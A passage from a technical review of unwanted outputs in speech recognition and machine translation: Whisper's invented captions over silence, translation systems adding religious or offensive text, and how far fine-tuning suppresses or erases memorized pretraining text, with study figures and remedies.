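Whisper was trained largely on captions, so it may produce credits such as "Subtitles by the Amara.org community" because they are common in captions generally. The credits are therefore not clear evidence that silence was mislabelled in the training data, even though no one says them in conversation. Koenecke and colleagues connect the sign-offs to reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4. Those reports are about how Whisper's output was used, so they are only indirect evidence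 about its training data.

Mislabelled silence is a poor explanation for another example from the study, in which a speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". In one run Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and in the other a step about dipping sticks in egg wash. Both additions continue the speaker's words as a recipe would, which is what a language model does when it has only the preceding text to predict from.

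A comparison in *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) also points to the decoder. Whisper large-v3 produced output for 99.97% of the clips in UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short clips of city noise, while a recognizer without this kind of text decoder produced output for 13.52%. The two systems may also differ in their training data, so the decoder may not account for the whole difference.

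The encoder seems to contribute too. Aparin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the encoder's activations (the values it computes for a given input), which non-speech clips would get past Whisper's no-speech rule. It scored about 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the encoder already represents some noises differently before the decoder writes anything. This could be because the model learned to associate certain sounds with text, or because those noises resemble speech.

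OpenAI once traced a similar fault to Whisper's training data. Early versions of the model tended to insert speakers' names, almost always wrong ones, because many training transcripts named the speaker and 30 seconds of audio is seldom enough to identify who is talking. Briefly fine-tuning the model on transcripts without speaker names removed the behaviour.

A direct test would start by comparing how often credits accompany silent segments in the training data with how often they appear overall. OpenAI released Whisper's weights and code but not its dataset. However, *OLMoASR* (2025) describes an open pool of three million hours of web audio with transcripts. Researchers could count the credits there, then train two models on the same data, but with the credits removed from silent segments for the second model. Mislabelling would be the main cause if the second model wrote nothing for silent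 segments, while other fluent text would point to the decoder's tendency to predict likely text. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. For now, both causes probably operate, with mislabelling more important for sign-offs over silence and the decoder's tendency more important for sentences added to real speech.

### Why published rates differ so much

A rate of 1.4% and one of 99.97% can both be correct for Whisper, because they measure different things. Zolkepli shows that even the definition of output matters. The 61.9% mentioned earlier, for large-v3 on 42 clips of room noise, counts only outputs that contain words. If a lone full stop counts too, the rate is 100%. Three research teams tested large-v3 on UrbanSound8K and reported three different rates:

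| Study | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any output at all | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | A clip that gets past Whisper's two-part no-speech rule | 95–96% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Output that remains after discarding clips with a no-speech probability above 0.6 | 76.08% |

The highest figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the output for 55.2% of the clips was just the word "so". Only 8.5% of the invented outputs were longer than five tokens. A count of the long ones would be more useful to someone reading the transcripts.

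The choice of recordings has an even larger effect. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips in which the model either repeated itself at length or wrote words where a speech detector found no voice. These made up 54.70% of the clips searched in AudioSet, a collection of unedited YouTube clips, but only 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which draws on podcasts and YouTube but keeps only the parts with speech, and 0.01% in a collection of carefully read speech. A developer who tests on clean, trimmed recordings will therefore rarely see the problem.

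### Remedies outside the model

The simplest remedies are to remove the silence before transcription or the invented phrases after it. Barański and colleagues compared several of these by adding noises to short recordings of speech. They measured the word error rate, which is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the system got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number actually spoken. The rate can exceed 100%, because there is no limit to how many words a system can add.

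| Remedy | Noise before or after the speech | Noise also during the speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| Follow only one candidate transcript while decoding | 107.2% | 112.3% |
| Whisper's own setting for skipping long silences | 39.8% | 53.7% |
| WebRTC speech detector | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Silero speech detector | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Remove repetitions and known phrases afterwards | 17.1% | 21.1% |
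| Silero, then remove repetitions and known phrases | 6.5% | 9.4% |

A good speech detector removed most of the errors, but a poor one left most of them. Even Silero may do worse on other sounds. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a version of it correctly classified only 61% of environmental noise clips, which would let up to two-fifths of such noises through to Whisper.

The phrase list is more fundamentally limited because it must leave out expressions that people often use. Barański and colleagues therefore omitted "thank you", the most common invention. In their results, the list reduces the rate of detected inventions to exactly zero. This was guaranteed, because they detected inventions by looking for repetitions and phrases on the list, so the word error rates are better evidence of the list's effect.

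Phrase lists work best on audio already known to contain no speech. Zolkepli merged several public lists into one with 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On real clips with no speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched an entry. On speech clips from the same collection, roughly a fifth of outputs also matched, and deleting those could remove things people had really said.

Zolkepli argues that these remedies are fragile because they disappear when a company runs Whisper on other software. For example, vLLM, a program for serving models, offers none of Whisper's built-in thresholds. That is a fair objection to the thresholds, but not to a separate speech detector or a phrase list, which a company can run before or after any model.

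### Teaching a model to write nothing

Training offers a more lasting fix, and the obvious method is to show the model noise paired with empty transcripts. *Swedish Whispers* reports adding 100 hours of such audio. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper's whole decoder on noise alone. The share of city noise clips for which the model wrote text fell from 99.97% to 0.01%, but the word error rate on ordinary English speech rose from about 2% to 100%. The correct transcript was empty in every training example, so the training rewarded the model for ignoring the audio.

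Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had mixed non-speech audio into its training data. The Malay version wrote words for 9.3% of non-speech clips, compared with 80.7% for the model it was built on. But it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for the original model, and it wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips in which a speaker repeated something. The developers had also specialized the model in Malay, so the non-speech audio may not explain all of the difference.

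Dropped speech affects the same people as invented speech. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), large-v3 had a word error rate of 38.4% for speakers with aphasia and 25.0% for a control group. The worst results came from long passages that the model invented and from real speech that it marked as silence.

Zolkepli's fix trains the model to distinguish noise from a voice actually saying a phrase. It selects the phrases in the merged list that researchers had seen Whisper invent at least twice and uses speech synthesis to produce recordings of them. The model then trains on noise paired with an empty transcript and on recordings paired with the words spoken, such as "thank you for watching". It can no longer do well by suppressing the phrase everywhere, so it has to use the audio.

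To measure the effect, Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 different ways, each time once with 22,845 of the spoken phrases and once without. Adding the phrases reduced invented words on real voice-free audio in 31 of the 33 pairs, by a median of about 12 percentage points, and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The version that Zolkepli judged best compares with its twin as follows:

| Measure | Original large-v3 | Fine-tuned without the spoken phrases | Fine-tuned with them |
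|---|---|---|---|
| Words written on real voice-free clips | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Average character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

On the 42 clips of room noise, the repaired model's rate fell from 61.9% to 2.4% (one clip), a large improvement over the original. But this is one of the two pairs in which adding the phrases made the model less likely to leave a clip blank, and the repaired model still writes words on nearly half of the real voice-free clips. It is also worse than the original in many languages.

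The experiment doesn't show that the spoken phrases have to be the ones the model invents. Adding them also cut the share of training clips with empty transcripts from 77% to 47%, and any other speech might have helped in the same way. Zolkepli thinks this change in balance is part of how the repair works. A third set of runs, using an equal number of ordinary sentences instead, would show how much the choice of phrases matters. The test phrases were synthetic too, so some of the gain may come from the model's familiarity with artificial voices.

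### Models trained on Whisper's transcripts

Developers often use Whisper to train other speech models, a process called distillation. They run Whisper on large amounts of unlabelled audio, then train a second model to reproduce the transcripts. Distil-Whisper and the Japanese model Kotoba-Whisper were made this way. NVIDIA also used Whisper transcripts to build Granary, a dataset on which it trained its Canary and Parakeet recognizers.

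These projects filter out bad transcripts first, and Zolkepli argues that the filtering hides the fault without fixing it. If Whisper labelled a clip of music "thank you for watching", the filter removes the clip. The student doesn't learn the phrase from that clip, but it doesn't learn to write nothing over music either. Most of these datasets also consist of segments chosen because they contain speech, so the student responds to silence using whatever patterns it learned from Whisper's text. If it then writes a sign-off, its training data may contain no silent clip with that label.

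This argument is reasonable, but Zolkepli did not test any of the students named above, and some evidence goes against it. Wang and colleagues note that Distil-Whisper's developers found it less prone than Whisper to inventing text on long recordings. NVIDIA added non-speech audio when it trained Canary, which addresses the gap directly but may have made the model omit some speech. Running a given student on a few thousand clips of noise is an easy way to check whether it has inherited the fault.

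### Changing the model from inside

Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of Whisper that produce invented text. They examined the decoder's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. When they switched off three of the 20 heads in every decoder layer, the share of city-noise clips for which Whisper produced text fell from 99.97% to 24.10%, but errors on real speech rose. They then restored the heads and fine-tuned only those three in each layer on 105 hours of noise with empty transcripts. This lowered the share to 15.51%, while the word error rate on clean audiobook recordings rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. These results may somewhat overstate the improvement, because they chose the heads using the same set of city noises on which they tested the finished model.

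Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala leave the weights alone and edit the decoder's activations while it runs. They compare the activations on noises that produced text with those on noises that didn't, and find the few directions in which the two groups differ most. They then subtract that part from each activation vector h:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

The rows of B are the chosen directions, and α sets how much of them to remove. The edit raises the probability of the no-speech marker, so Whisper's own rule discards more invented text. To protect real speech, the researchers apply the edit only when the unedited model gives the marker a probability of at least 0.05. On city noise, the rate of invented text fell from 76.08% to 2.74%. But the word error rate on clean audiobooks rose from 4.06% to 6.17%, and Whisper wrongly rejected 2.86% of the speech recordings as silence, up from almost none.

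Aparin and colleagues intervene earlier, in the encoder. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero. Adjusting ten of these features at each of two layers reduced the rate of invented text across three collections of noise from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a modest loss of accuracy in English. On one Chinese test, the character error rate rose from 9.29% to 59.92%. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder had not learned from Chinese speech.

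An ordinary speech detector compares well with the internal repairs. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also tested WhisperX, a version of Whisper that removes silence and noise before transcription. Averaged over three collections of noise, it produced invented text for 5.24% of clips, compared with 4.09% for their own method. It made fewer than half as many errors as their method on clean speech, with a word error rate of 2.67%, and rejected none of the speech recordings. A good detector is the better first choice for a company that can run a second program alongside Whisper. The internal repairs are more useful where that isn't possible, or as a second safeguard against noises that a detector mistakes for speech.

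## Why do translation systems add text that the source does not contain?

In July 2018, users found that Google Translate could turn meaningless input into religious prophecy, a fault much like Whisper's invented sign-offs. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that translating "dog" typed 19 times from Maori into English produced a warning about the Doomsday Clock, the end times and the return of Jesus. Strings of "ag", translated from Somali, produced lines about the sons of Gershon, a family in the Old Testament.

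*Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (Kelleher, 2018) repeats a Google spokesperson's remark that nonsense input simply generates nonsense, which doesn't explain why the output was religious. Two outside researchers gave Motherboard a fuller explanation. Alexander Rush of Harvard said that these systems learn to produce text resembling human language whatever the input. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies pointed out that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have little translated text, while the Bible exists in many languages. Google may therefore have trained on the Bible, and the model may have output part of its training data.

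This explanation is plausible but unproven. Several Somali outputs resembled specific verses, but Google declined to say whether its training data included religious texts. The Bible also can't be the only source, because the Doomsday Clock dates from the twentieth century. Outsiders can no longer test the idea on the 2018 system, since Google Translate now uses Gemini models.

Translation systems of that period usually had no separate pretraining stage. They learned from source sentences paired with their supposed translations. Developers collected many of these pairs from the web automatically, so broad and largely unchecked data could still affect the output.

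### Sentence pairs learned by heart

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, investigated whether a model is more likely to fail on sentences it has memorized. They trained ten small German–English models, each on a random 101,000 of the 160,000 sentence pairs in a collection of TED talks. Any given pair was therefore in the training data of some models and missing from that of others. Following a method that Vitaly Feldman had co-developed to test his long-tail theory, they gave each pair i a memorization score:

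mem(i) = average quality with pair i in the training data − average quality without it

Quality here means how closely the model's translation overlaps with the human one, from 0 to 1. The German for "they have the same brain, and the same EEG" scored 0 because models translated it equally well whether or not they had seen it in training. A line of eating noises, "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", scored 0.94 because a model is unlikely to translate it as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" unless that pair was in its training data.

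The researchers took the 100 pairs with the highest scores and 100 others at random. They put one common word in front of each German sentence, trying 30 words in turn. A sentence failed if the model had translated the original acceptably but gave an almost entirely different translation of the altered version. Of the 100 memorized sentences, 51 failed at least once, compared with one of the random sentences. The model also used fewer of the source words when translating memorized sentences, which suggests that it had learned each pair as a unit.

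The size of the gap depends on how the researchers measured quality. When they counted only exact matches with the human translation, the gap was eight failures against four. The most memorized sentences were also odd, full of repetition and arithmetic, and that alone may make them fragile. A comparison with equally odd sentences that the model had not memorized would separate the effect of memorization from the effect of oddness.

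Larger systems seem to withstand small changes to the source text better. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves et al., 2023) tested Meta's M2M-100 models, which cover 100 languages and were trained on 7.5 billion sentences. Misspellings, extra words and capitalization errors caused the models to hallucinate in at most 0.3% of cases on average, even for languages with little training data.

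### Mismatched training pairs

Some translations in the training data are wrong. In the TED collection, a German sentence meaning "and we had no idea where he was" is paired with "it looks like the technological problem is solved". To see what such errors do, Raunak and colleagues made four versions of the collection, each with 21,000 mismatched pairs (about 12% of the new total) added in a different pattern. They trained a model on each version and read its translations of 21 German sentences.

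| Mismatched pairs added | Translations of the 21 test sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No inventions |
| 21,000 sources, each with a different wrong translation | 7 unrelated to the source |
| 21 wrong translations, each attached to 1,000 different sources | 9 unrelated to the source, 8 of them exact copies of training sentences |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different wrong translations | 16 stuck repeating a phrase |
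| 21 sources, each with one wrong translation repeated 1,000 times | All 21 wrong translations reproduced exactly |

The clearest leaks came from translations that the training data paired with many different source sentences. Given a German sentence about an unpleasant situation, one model wrote that a football player had never experienced a victory like this. The German sentence wasn't in its training data, but the football sentence appeared there 1,000 times, each time with a different source, so the model had learned to produce it regardless of the input.

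A subtitle credit that appears over many different sounds would follow the same pattern. The experiment therefore supports the idea that Whisper learned its sign-offs from mislabelled silence, but it can't prove this, because Whisper is a different kind of system from the one tested.

The test was small, and in the English-to-German direction only two of the 21 outputs were copies. The mismatched sources also came from a collection other than the TED talks, so the model may have learned to give stock answers to a certain kind of sentence. On ordinary TED sentences, all five German-to-English models scored almost the same on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations (33.3 to 34.0), so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the fault.

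### When one model trains another

Developers often enlarge their training data with a model's translations, which can multiply mistakes. They may use distillation, as with Whisper's transcripts, or backtranslation, in which a model translates ordinary text from the target language into the source language to create new training pairs.

Raunak and colleagues measured this by automatically counting suspect translations, which they defined as those among the 1% least similar in meaning to their sources that were also either repetitive or shared by several different sources. The human translations in the TED collection contained 41. When models retranslated the same sentences, the one trained on the unaltered collection produced 120 and the one trained on stock translations produced 688. If a student model were trained on the latter's translations, its training data would contain about 17 times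 as many suspect pairs as the original TED collection. The model trained on stock translations also produced 7,280 suspect outputs when it backtranslated a million English sentences.

The researchers didn't train any students on these outputs. Guerreiro and colleagues, however, found that SMaLL100, a small model distilled from M2M-100, produced invented, offensive text that copied its teacher's. But it invented text far less often overall. Between English and languages with little training data, it did so in 2.4% of translations on average, compared with 11.2% for its teacher. They suggest this is because its training gave every language pair equal weight and its smaller decoder relied more on the source. Distillation can therefore pass on particular phrases while making invented text less common.

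Their study also provides the direct evidence that was missing in 2018. More than one in eight of the M2M-100 models' inventions in Tamil contained offensive words. Many of these closely resembled one another, and the same ones appeared for different source sentences and in different models. The researchers searched the web data used to build the training set and found reference translations that exactly matched the offensive outputs, which showed that the models had memorized them. Making the model larger did not reliably reduce this memorized text.

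### How offensive words enter a translation

Added toxicity is offensive wording that appears in a translation but has no offensive counterpart in the source. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a system can add it. The system can mistranslate a harmless word, as when "gangly" in "I'm a gangly child" became a Catalan word for "bastard", or it can produce an offensive word that corresponds to nothing in the source.

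One way to tell mistranslations from added text is to estimate how much of the influence on each output word came from the source and how much came from the words already written. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), the report on Meta's translation project for 200 languages, gives examples of both. Meta's model mistranslated the Northern Kurdish for "claw" as "penis", and 68% of the influence on that word came from the source. The model also translated a Quechua sentence about treating symptoms as "It's a pain in the ass". Only 20% of the influence on "ass" came from the source, since the word often follows "pain in the" in English.

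To measure the problem, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues translated 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages with a No Language Left Behind model. Most of the sentences came from templates that combine a noun with one of nearly 600 descriptions of people, such as "I am a disabled parent". They then searched each translation for words on a list of offensive terms in that language. None of the English sentences contained a listed word.

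The share of translations with a listed word ranged from 0% to 5% and averaged 0.36% across languages. The researchers excluded languages with higher rates because they considered those languages' word lists faulty, so the upper limit is partly artificial. All but 13 languages were below 1%. Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin were above 2%.

Sentences containing made-up words such as "blicket" had the highest rate of any category, at 3.0%. As with "dog" typed 19 times, the model had little to translate. But some of these words resemble real slang, such as "doff", which is close to a South African word for "stupid", so part of the 3.0% may be mistranslation. Sentences about sexual orientation had the next highest rate, at 1.5%, often because the model replaced a neutral term with a slur.

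Native speakers checked every flagged translation in eight languages, counting the two Chinese scripts separately. All 1,827 flagged sentences in Spanish were offensive, as were all but one of the 898 in French. False alarms made up 36% of the flags in Western Persian and 59% in Simplified Chinese, so the rates for languages without this check are uncertain.

The evidence on how much of this was invention is weaker. The researchers treated a word as probably invented if less than 40% of the influence on it came from the source. Among words that the method linked to the description in the source, 54% of the offensive ones and 45% of the harmless ones fell below that threshold. The difference is real, but it's too small to show whether a particular word was invented. Both routes clearly exist, but their shares are unknown.

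### Removing one-sided pairs

When Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues looked for offensive words in their training data, they found many translation pairs with offensive words on only one side. A large proportion of the pairs they sampled were misaligned, usually because the offensive part was missing from the other side. Training on such pairs can teach a model to add insults that are not in the source.

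Their filter counts the listed words on each side of a pair and removes the pair if the counts differ by two or more. It keeps pairs that are offensive on both sides, because the model needs them to translate offensive language faithfully. The researchers set the threshold at two because a single listed word is often a false alarm.

After filtering, the number of offensive items in the output fell only slightly across ten translation directions, from 208 to 197, and for translation into Venetian it rose from 14 to 22. The toxicity filter was part of a larger pipeline that also discarded duplicates, wrong-language sentences and other poor pairs. In total, the pipeline removed between a fifth and three-fifths of the training data. Translation quality improved in nine of the ten directions, but this comparison doesn't show what the toxicity filter contributed.

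Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues tested the filter separately, training models from English into the same eight target languages on differently filtered data. Added together, their counts of flagged translations were:

| Training pairs removed | Flagged translations |
|---|---|
| None | 17,080 |
| Counts differ by two or more | 14,007 |
| Counts differ at all | 1,853 |
| Any listed word on either side | 1,304 |

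The threshold of two used in No Language Left Behind reduced the total by only 18%, while removing every unbalanced pair reduced it by 89%. The choice of threshold probably explains much of the disappointing result in the larger project. Removing all offensive language reduced the total little further, and it would leave the model without examples of how to translate an insult. Removing the unbalanced pairs hardly changed translation quality, except in French, where the unfiltered model was so much worse than the others that something else had probably gone wrong.

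This is strong evidence that one-sided pairs cause much of the measured problem. However, the same word lists were used to select pairs for removal and to count the remaining failures, so the test can't detect abuse that the lists leave out, which may be a lot. When Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues separately checked the lists on public comments, they caught 71% of the offensive comments in English but only 23% on average in machine translations of those comments. Later methods such as MinTox and ReSeTOX intervene during translation instead of changing the data.

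### Has the problem shrunk, or do the tests miss it?

Recent figures on added toxicity look reassuring. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, present a family of Meta translation models covering more than 1,600 languages. They tested two of these models and two older systems in 207 languages, using a trained classifier instead of word lists. They scored each source and translation, adjusted both scores for the usual level in their language, and subtracted the source score from the translation score. They flagged a translation if the increase exceeded a threshold and its estimated probability of being toxic was at least 20%.

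| System | Flagged, into English | Flagged, out of English |
|---|---|---|
| No Language Left Behind, 3 billion weights | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| OMT-NLLB | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA | 0.52% | 0.06% |

Both new models had lower rates than the 2022 system on the same test, which is some evidence of improvement. But Alastruey and colleagues caution that the test sentences, which were professionally written and harmless, may rarely trigger added toxicity. They also set the thresholds so that only about 5% of the translation pairs in the same collection would exceed them, which partly explains the low rates there.

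The choice of test sentences affects how often a model produces offensive translations. In an earlier comparison, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues ran one model on both their template sentences and FLORES-200, a standard test drawn from Wikimedia text, and had people check the flagged translations in the eight languages. They confirmed 13,375 offensive translations from the templates and five from FLORES-200. Most of that gap arises because the template set is 467 times as large, but the templates still produced about six times as many offensive translations per sentence.

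The results also depend on the detector. Using word lists, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues flagged three times as many translations out of English as into it. The classifier used in 2026 flagged far more translations into English than out of it, even for a model from the same 2022 family. Differences in the test sentences may contribute, but at least one of the detectors probably misses many cases in one direction.

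Current systems still invent text when translating from languages with little training data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined translations into English by general-purpose language models, including Gemini. Invented text was common for Dinka and Kanuri, and in medical conversations the models often invented the entire output. Many of the inventions were religious, as in 2018, and others were racist, sexist or violent. This was a preliminary reading of selected languages and gives no overall rate.

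*LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) tested five language models on translation between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language. Human judges found invented or inconsistent content in roughly 12% to 17% of translations. These figures overstate how often the models added unrelated text, because they also count ordinary errors of meaning.

The kind of text that translation systems add may also be changing. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes additions from language models that are perfectly fluent and only partly detached from the source. These are harder to detect than the endless repetitions of older systems, so a drop in the number of detected additions could partly reflect additions that detectors miss.

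The problem has probably shrunk for widely used languages. The largest M2M-100 model produced no detectable inventions in ten directions between English and languages with plentiful data. There is too little evidence to conclude the same for smaller languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls better multilingual tests the most pressing need and warns that progress is easy to overstate without them. A more demanding test would run the template sentences, nonsense words and everyday medical conversations through current systems in languages such as Dinka, and have native speakers check both flagged and unflagged translations.

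## Does fine-tuning on one task erase text memorized in pretraining?

Many current products, unlike the translation systems of 2018, start from a pretrained model, which may have memorized web text before any training on its task. If fine-tuning erased that text, it would prevent leaks as well as specialize the model.

### Overwriting and suppression

Because all tasks share the same weights, enough fine-tuning could erase a passage memorized in pretraining. If so, recall of the passage should keep falling as fine-tuning continues, longer prompts shouldn't help, and the model should recover the passage only by training on it again.

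Fine-tuning might suppress a memorized passage rather than erase it, by making another continuation more likely where the passage used to begin. Suppose the base model scores the passage's first token 5 points above its nearest rival. If only those two tokens matter, the passage's token has a 99.3% chance. If fine-tuning then raises the rival by 8 points, that chance falls to 4.7%, and greedy decoding never picks the token. The rest of the passage could still be intact, and the model might reproduce it if the prompt includes the first few words. So if fine-tuning suppresses text, recall should improve when the prompt contains more of the passage, and it may recover after further training on something else.

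A model that fails to recite a passage may still have kept it, because a particular prompt may not bring out text the model encodes. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues do not estimate their test's false negatives.

### GPT-2 after training on Wikipedia

In an early test, *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?* (Borkar, 2023) examined a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Borkar generated 2,000 samples, using either no prompt or ten random tokens of web text. The output included a phone number, web addresses, a Twitter handle and a parcel tracking number. None of these were in the Wikipedia collection, but Borkar found them online and concluded that the model had retained them from pretraining.

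In these samples, text from pretraining usually appeared in the first few lines, before the output took on the format of a Wikipedia article. This fits the idea that fine-tuning suppresses memorized text without erasing it, since fine-tuning seems to have had less influence before the output began to look like Wikipedia.

The evidence is weaker for some items than for others. Borkar searched the internet rather than GPT-2's training data, and a search can't always separate a memorized number from an invented one. For example, any valid pair of coordinates points to some location, and PubMed, a database of medical papers, numbers its entries in sequence, so an invented number will often match a real paper. A working web address is harder to produce by accident. Borkar also gives no comparable count for the original GPT-2, so we can't tell from the experiment how much memorized text the fine-tuning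 removed.

### Code models before and after fine-tuning

In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) measured memorization before and after fine-tuning in StarCoder2, a family of code models with public training data. They fine-tuned three sizes of the model to complete lines of Java, making three passes over 20,000 files. They tested each model on 1,000 Java passages that each had more than three duplicates in the pretraining data. The model received 100 to 250 tokens of context and had to reproduce the next 50 exactly.

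| Model size | Context | Completed before | Completed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100 tokens | 38.9% | 10.5% |
| 3 billion weights | 250 tokens | 48.3% | 15.0% |
| 7 billion weights | 100 tokens | 39.5% | 11.6% |
| 7 billion weights | 250 tokens | 49.8% | 17.8% |
| 15 billion weights | 100 tokens | 45.5% | 15.5% |
| 15 billion weights | 250 tokens | 54.9% | 23.5% |

With 100 tokens of context, fine-tuning cut recall by roughly two-thirds to three-quarters, but some of the text the model no longer recalled was still in it. Extending the context to 250 tokens raised the largest fine-tuned model's score by about half, compared with about a fifth for the original model.

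Nearly all of the loss came during the first pass through the Java files. The largest model fell from 45.5% to 14.5%, then stayed about level. The middle model fell from 39.5% to 1.5%, then rose to 11.0% after the second pass. Salerno and colleagues had excluded test passages that also occurred in the fine-tuning files, so the second pass shouldn't have taught the model those passages again. They suggest that the model was still adjusting to unfamiliar data during the first pass. If so, much of the missing text was then suppressed, not erased.

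Some of these completions may be predictions rather than memorized text. Before any fine-tuning, the smallest model could already complete 26.3% of a set of frequently repeated passages from the new Java files, which it had supposedly never seen. Java is repetitive, and the filter that removed duplicates may have missed some text the model had already seen. So the middle model's rebound could partly come from regaining its ability to predict Java.

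### Why some text lasts longer

Two of the researchers also sorted the test passages by type. The results for the smallest model, with 100 tokens of context, show how uneven the loss was:

| Type of text | Passages tested | Completed before | Completed after | Count after as a share of count before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 388 | 115 | 53 | 46% |
| Data listings | 164 | 124 | 31 | 25% |
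| Documentation | 173 | 32 | 4 | 13% |
| Licences | 124 | 85 | 8 | 9% |

Recall of licences fell from 68.55% of the passages tested to 6.45% after fine-tuning. Data listings, such as dictionaries of stored values, had the highest recall both before fine-tuning, at 75.61%, and after it, at 18.90%. Salerno and colleagues describe them as the most durable type because of the second figure, but program code kept a larger part of its original recall in all three model sizes.

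The models may have reproduced fewer of the licences memorized in pretraining because the fine-tuning files contained different ones. Those files came from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. StarCoder2's developers had excluded such projects from pretraining. Java files often open with a legal notice, so the models were learning new legal text for the same position in a file. After fine-tuning, the smallest model completed 185 of 284 licence passages from the new files. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on the same files without their legal notices would test this explanation. If that copy retained the old licences about as well as it retained the data listings, the new licences would be the likely cause of the loss.

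Competition from the fine-tuning examples would mainly displace memorized text that begins like them. A model fine-tuned on customer emails might lose emails it had memorized in pretraining but keep news articles, and a single unusual request could still make it output an article.

Memorized program code may survive fine-tuning because the model keeps using the same patterns to complete new Java. In controlled experiments, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that when models memorized sequences resembling natural text, the memorized material became entangled with general language ability, which made it hard to remove afterwards. They studied methods that remove memorized text from particular neurons, so the result is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

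That explanation doesn't fit a list of arbitrary values, which has little to do with general skill. Data listings may survive because the model had learned them firmly. In the example above, raising a rival token's score by 8 points was enough to block a passage whose first token led by 5. If the lead had been 12 points, the original token would still have had a 98% chance. Text that appears many times in the training data could survive for the same reason, since repetition strengthens memorization.

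### Preserving skills may preserve unwanted text

Developers usually treat forgetting as a fault, because a model that loses old text may also lose general ability. They often try to prevent it by mixing some pretraining data into the fine-tuning data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much is needed. They trained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text with 0% to 5% pretraining data mixed in. As little as 1% prevented most of the forgetting, with little effect on performance in the new domain.

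They define forgetting as a rise in pretraining loss, the quantity that pretraining minimizes, averaged over tokens. Their formula for the loss after fine-tuning is

L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

Here L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct tokens in the fine-tuning data, N is the number of weights and p is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. The researchers fitted the other constants separately for each kind of text. More fine-tuning data increases forgetting, while a larger model or a larger share of pretraining data reduces it.

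For code from GitHub, B is 1,512. With 1% pretraining data, 1 + Bp is about 16, which reduces forgetting as much as using a model 16 times as large. Since α is 0.61 for this data, the middle term of the formula shrinks by a factor of more than five.

A developer who uses this method to keep a model fluent may also keep its memorized text. This is an inference, because Bethune and colleagues measured average loss, not verbatim recall. A model can lose much of its recall while its average loss hardly changes. If fine-tuning lowered the log probability of every token in a memorized passage by just 0.1, the chance of producing 50 of those tokens in a row would fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. Preventing most of the rise in average loss therefore wouldn't guarantee that every passage survived.

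The text that models memorize best is still likely to appear most often in the mixture. If fine-tuning used the same batch size as pretraining, the largest model would see at most about 14 million tokens of old data, out of the 100 billion in its pretraining. A page that occurred once in pretraining would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of appearing again, while a licence that occurred 70,000 times would appear about ten times. Developers could leave licences, personal details and abusive material out of the 1%, but the experiments don't show whether models would then forget such text.

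### Can unrelated training bring old text back?

If fine-tuning only suppresses memorized text, later fine-tuning might make the model produce it again. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, report that this happened with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They fine-tuned the models to expand plot summaries into prose, a plausible job for a commercial writing assistant, then tested them on books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text from books by 32 other authors.

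The fine-tuned models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some books. Across all the experiments, the longest unbroken copied passage exceeded 460 words. Without the extra fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of only 7.4% on the same tests and copied no more than 26 words in a row.

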